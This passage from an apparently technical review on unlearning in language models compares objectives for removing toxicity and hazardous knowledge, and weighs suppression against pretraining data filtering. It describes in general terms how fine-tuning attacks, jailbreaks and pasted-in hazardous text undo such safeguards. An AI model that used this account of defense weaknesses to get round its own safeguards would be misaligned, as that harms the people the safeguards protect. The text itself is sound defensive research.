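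### The same approach on toxicity

In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (May 2026) argue that unlearning needs different objectives for different goals, much as post-training does. They began with hazardous knowledge, for which they changed RMU in two ways. Their version compares the directions of activation vectors, not their lengths, so $c$ no longer matters. It also uses reinforcement learning to adjust $\alpha$ during training, because the best value differed a lot between models.

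When they reused this objective on toxic text, toxicity fell by only 2 to 3%. So they wrote another one. At each of several layers, they trained a linear probe to tell toxic text from other text, which gives a toxicity direction $w_i$ for layer $i$. The new forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{tox}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{toxic}}}\left[\sum_{i\in I}\big(h^{(i)}_\theta(x)\cdot w_i\big)^2\right]$$

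where $h^{(i)}_\theta(x)$ stands for the activations at layer $i$ on the last token of $x$, and $I$ is the set of chosen layers. The loss is zero when the activations have no component along any of the toxicity directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions from different layers mostly had cosine similarities below 0.5, so a single direction would not have served for the whole network. The main experiments used nine layers, three each from the early, middle and late parts. With this objective toxicity fell by 6 to 24% across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

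Atil and colleagues combine forgetting and general ability in one score,

$$S = \bar U\cdot\bar R, \qquad \bar R = \max\!\left(0,\;\frac{R-0.25}{0.75}\right)$$

where $R$ is accuracy on MMLU. For toxicity, $\bar U$ is 1 minus the toxicity of the outputs. For hazardous knowledge, it is highest when accuracy on WMDP is at the level of guessing. A model that has unlearned nothing still gets a score of around 0.3, so the gains matter more than the scores themselves:

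| Model | Knowledge: original | Knowledge: RMU | Knowledge: new objective | Toxicity: original | Toxicity: RMU | Toxicity: new objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

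Llama scored 0.00 because the knowledge objective destroyed its general ability. $\bar U$ could reach zero only if Llama answered every hazardous question correctly, so the zero must come from $\bar R$, with MMLU accuracy at about the level of guessing. On toxicity, Llama gained 0.09 and the other three models gained 0.02 or 0.03. Atil and colleagues name Mistral among the models with the strongest gains, but its combined score rose by only 0.02, perhaps because it lost some general ability along with its toxicity.

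### Two problems, or one that needs more layers?

These results show that an objective built for hazardous text doesn't transfer to toxicity without changes. They are weaker evidence that hazardous text and toxicity are distinct unlearning problems.

The new toxicity objective differs from the old one in several ways, including the number of layers it uses. When Atil and colleagues varied that number on Llama, versions with one or two layers stayed near the original level of toxicity. RMU's losses also apply to a single layer. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from using more layers, which might also help with hazardous knowledge. The paper does not report running the toxicity objective on hazardous knowledge, which would be needed to find out.

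RMU has also worked on a behavior. In the experiments on the ripple effect, it protected chat models from jailbreaks about as well as NPO did. Perhaps requests for criminal advice are easier for a model to recognize as one category than rudeness is.

Atil and colleagues measured toxicity with only one classifier, which they had trained on TRuST, their own collection of labeled text. They also built the probes from TRuST, so training and testing used the same definition of toxicity. They did not test whether the toxic behavior could be recovered, and their argument that unlearning weakens the toxic directions while alignment only bypasses them remains untested. The probes also find the directions a model uses to distinguish toxic text from other text, so flattening them could make the model worse at detecting abuse.

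### When suppression is enough

Whatever the objective, a developer has to decide whether suppression is enough, which depends on who holds the weights and where the harm lies.

With a hosted model, users send prompts to the developer's servers and never get the weights. The developer can filter prompts and answers, train against a new jailbreak when one appears, or withdraw the model. Some hosts let customers fine-tune a model, which could bring back what unlearning suppressed. Li and colleagues answer that the host can run unlearning again after the customer's fine-tuning, before anyone uses the model. They therefore don't require RMU to withstand further training, which is reasonable for a hosted model.

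They acknowledge that it does not work for released weights. Anyone can download the weights and train them further, and the developer can't recall the copies. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers could consistently undo earlier defenses within several hundred training steps. Their own much longer attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors.

Some outputs, such as insults, directly harm the person who reads them. A user who works for an hour to get the model to insult him is mostly responsible for the result, so the main concern is how often the model insults people who use it normally. Suppression is therefore usually enough, even for released weights. Someone who retrains a model to be abusive gains little that he couldn't have written himself, but he can then produce it in bulk, which is a serious concern for developers worried about organized harassment.

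Other harms come from the information itself. Working instructions for a toxin are equally dangerous whether they came from the first prompt or the ten-thousandth, and whoever gets them can pass them on. The developer therefore has to worry about the most determined attacker, and a low average rate of harmful answers is little reassurance. On a hosted model, suppression with good filters may reduce the risk to a level the developer can accept, though O'Brien and colleagues doubt that prompt filters will ever stop every attack. Suppression offers very little protection when the weights are released.

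### What it costs to remove knowledge

Removing dangerous information can also remove harmless knowledge, so it is not the obvious choice. RMU greatly lowered scores on virology and computer security, the two MMLU subjects closest to its targets, though it preserved scores on college biology and college computer science. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

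Much of this knowledge can be used for harm or for good. A description of a security flaw, for example, helps an attacker exploit it and an engineer repair it. Li and colleagues propose giving the public the unlearned model and giving approved users, such as virologists, the original. The host then has to check who its customers are and what they want the model for, and the arrangement can't work for models whose weights are released.

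General tests can miss the damage. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked a model that had undergone RMU what pigment makes plants green, and it answered chlorophyll. When they put a preface about a biosecurity review before the same question, it wrote "This is a saaaa". The RMU model scored 56.4% on ordinary MMLU questions but 29.4%, not far above guessing, when a WMDP question came first. RMU moves the activations for hazardous text towards a random target. Ling and colleagues propose moving them towards the activations for nearby harmless text instead. With their method, the score after a WMDP question was 43.0%, while the ordinary MMLU score stayed about the same, so part of the damage comes from RMU's design. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) makes the related criticism that RMU-type methods disturb all features alike, although hazardous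 and harmless knowledge overlap inside the model.

Even after a more precise method is applied, a model might recover what was removed by combining knowledge it still has. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from a capability, which comes from combining many pieces of knowledge. A model that has lost its knowledge of security exploits might rebuild them from basic programming concepts. A developer who also removed the underlying knowledge would, at the extreme, end up with something like the retain-only method.

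Removing knowledge can also weaken a model's own safety. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws may fail to notice them or avoid them in new situations. Their paper is a review and doesn't measure how often models rebuild lost capabilities or develop such blind spots. The reasoning is still plausible, and it gives suppression one advantage, since a model can refuse to explain how to build a weapon whether it memorized the answer or worked it out.

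### Filtering the pretraining data

A developer who has not yet trained the model can leave the dangerous text out. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology, using the topics that WMDP covers. Their filter works in two steps:

1. **A list of terms.** A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 biology papers. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this way, at almost no cost.
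2. **A classifier.** A small model, trained partly on examples that experts had labeled, reads the remaining documents and rejects those that seem hazardous.

The classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the language model. The stricter version of the filter skips the classifier and drops every document that the list catches.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The filtered models showed no loss of ability outside biology. On hazardous questions asked without showing the options, they did no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, they scored somewhat higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles activations on harmful text much as RMU does. This fits the suspicion that such methods can push multiple-choice scores below those of a model that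 simply lacks the knowledge.

Further training showed the difference between ignorance and disruption. After fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models gained no knowledge of hazardous biology. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of hazardous text, more than ten times what the other defenses withstood. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps isn't much for someone who already has the hardware, but they expect good training data to be harder to get.

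By the definition of removal, this is a better result than any unlearning method has achieved on knowledge from pretraining. The filtered model is also, in effect, a retrained reference, and O'Brien and colleagues released it along with the unfiltered one. Researchers therefore now have something close to the ignorant model $\theta_{\neg K}$ for a proxy of a real hazard.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each abstract along with its question. The filtered models answered well because they could read the answer in the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering worked best overall, but nothing they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. They also tried training on deliberately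 false biology, which added nothing over filtering and often raised the models' scores on hazardous questions.

The models were small and had no chat training, so the results may not carry over to larger ones. Filtering also can't fix an existing model unless its developer retrains it from scratch. By August 2025, several leading developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had said publicly that they filter pretraining data for harmful content. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked.

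Filtering works much less well on toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 projects, one by Maini and colleagues, that filtered toxic and otherwise harmful text out of the training data. After safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues also tested some of the Maini models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning.

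They suggest that a hazardous fact is precise and appears in few documents, so a model trained without those documents can't produce it. Toxicity needs no precise knowledge, and a model may have to learn about it in order to avoid it. This is a conjecture, and the toxicity projects used models of under 2 billion parameters and different tests. I would still give it more weight than the comparison of training objectives, because much the same filtering of training text gave a durable result for hazardous facts but not for toxicity.

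### A hosted chatbot that insults its customers

A travel company's customers complain that its chatbot insults them when they argue about refunds. The same model flags abusive hotel reviews, so it must still recognize insults.

The target is a behavior. $X$ is the set of messages a customer might plausibly send, including angry ones, and $B(x)$ is the set of replies to $x$ that the company's written policy counts as insults. The company accepts a failure rate $\varepsilon$ of one in a thousand.

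The forget set contains insulting replies from the chat logs and red teams. Their wording varies so that training doesn't just suppress one stock phrase. For each reply, the model writes a polite alternative, which an employee checks. The retain set contains ordinary service conversations and examples of flagging abusive reviews.

Polite replies are easy to produce here, so DPO is the natural choice. A small $\beta$ will probably make the bot resist jailbreaks better but may also make it refuse legitimate complaints, so the company should try several values. A filter on the replies can catch some of the remaining insults.

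**Test.** The company samples 3,000 new customer messages and finds no insults in the replies. If the true rate were one in a thousand, the chance of such a clean result would be

$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

so the company can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. It reports jailbreaks separately, since they are rare in normal traffic, and checks that the bot still handles complaints and flags reviews as well as before. Customers can't retrain the model, so the company doesn't need to test whether further training would bring the insults back.

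### Released weights and dangerous virology

A developer plans to release the weights of a new model and doesn't want it to know how to make viruses spread more easily.

The target here is knowledge. Experts define $K$ as the specialized methods for modifying viruses in this way, excluding college biology, basic virology and how vaccines work. The developer accepts that some of $K$ will remain derivable.

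The experts label hazardous papers and ordinary biology papers to train a filter. They also set aside a list of hazardous facts for testing, where knowing one doesn't help a model guess another.

The developer filters the data at every stage of pretraining, then adds circuit breaking to make it harder to use hazardous papers pasted into a prompt. An attacker can remove the circuit breaking, so the developer has to rely mainly on the filter. If the model already exists, the developer can try RMU or a more selective successor, but should expect either to fail the test.

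To test the model, the developer asks about the hazardous facts in several wordings and languages, without giving answer options. The model should do no better than one that never saw those facts. The developer then trains the model further, once on unrelated text and once on half of the hazardous facts, for at least the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues used. Accuracy on the other half should not change, apart from gains due to familiarity with the format. Finally, the developer asks harmless biology questions, some with a preface about biosecurity, to measure how much the protection has reduced the model's performance on them.

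If the hazardous facts come back, the developer should not release the weights. The developer can still offer the model as a hosted service, with filters for the public and fuller access for approved virologists.
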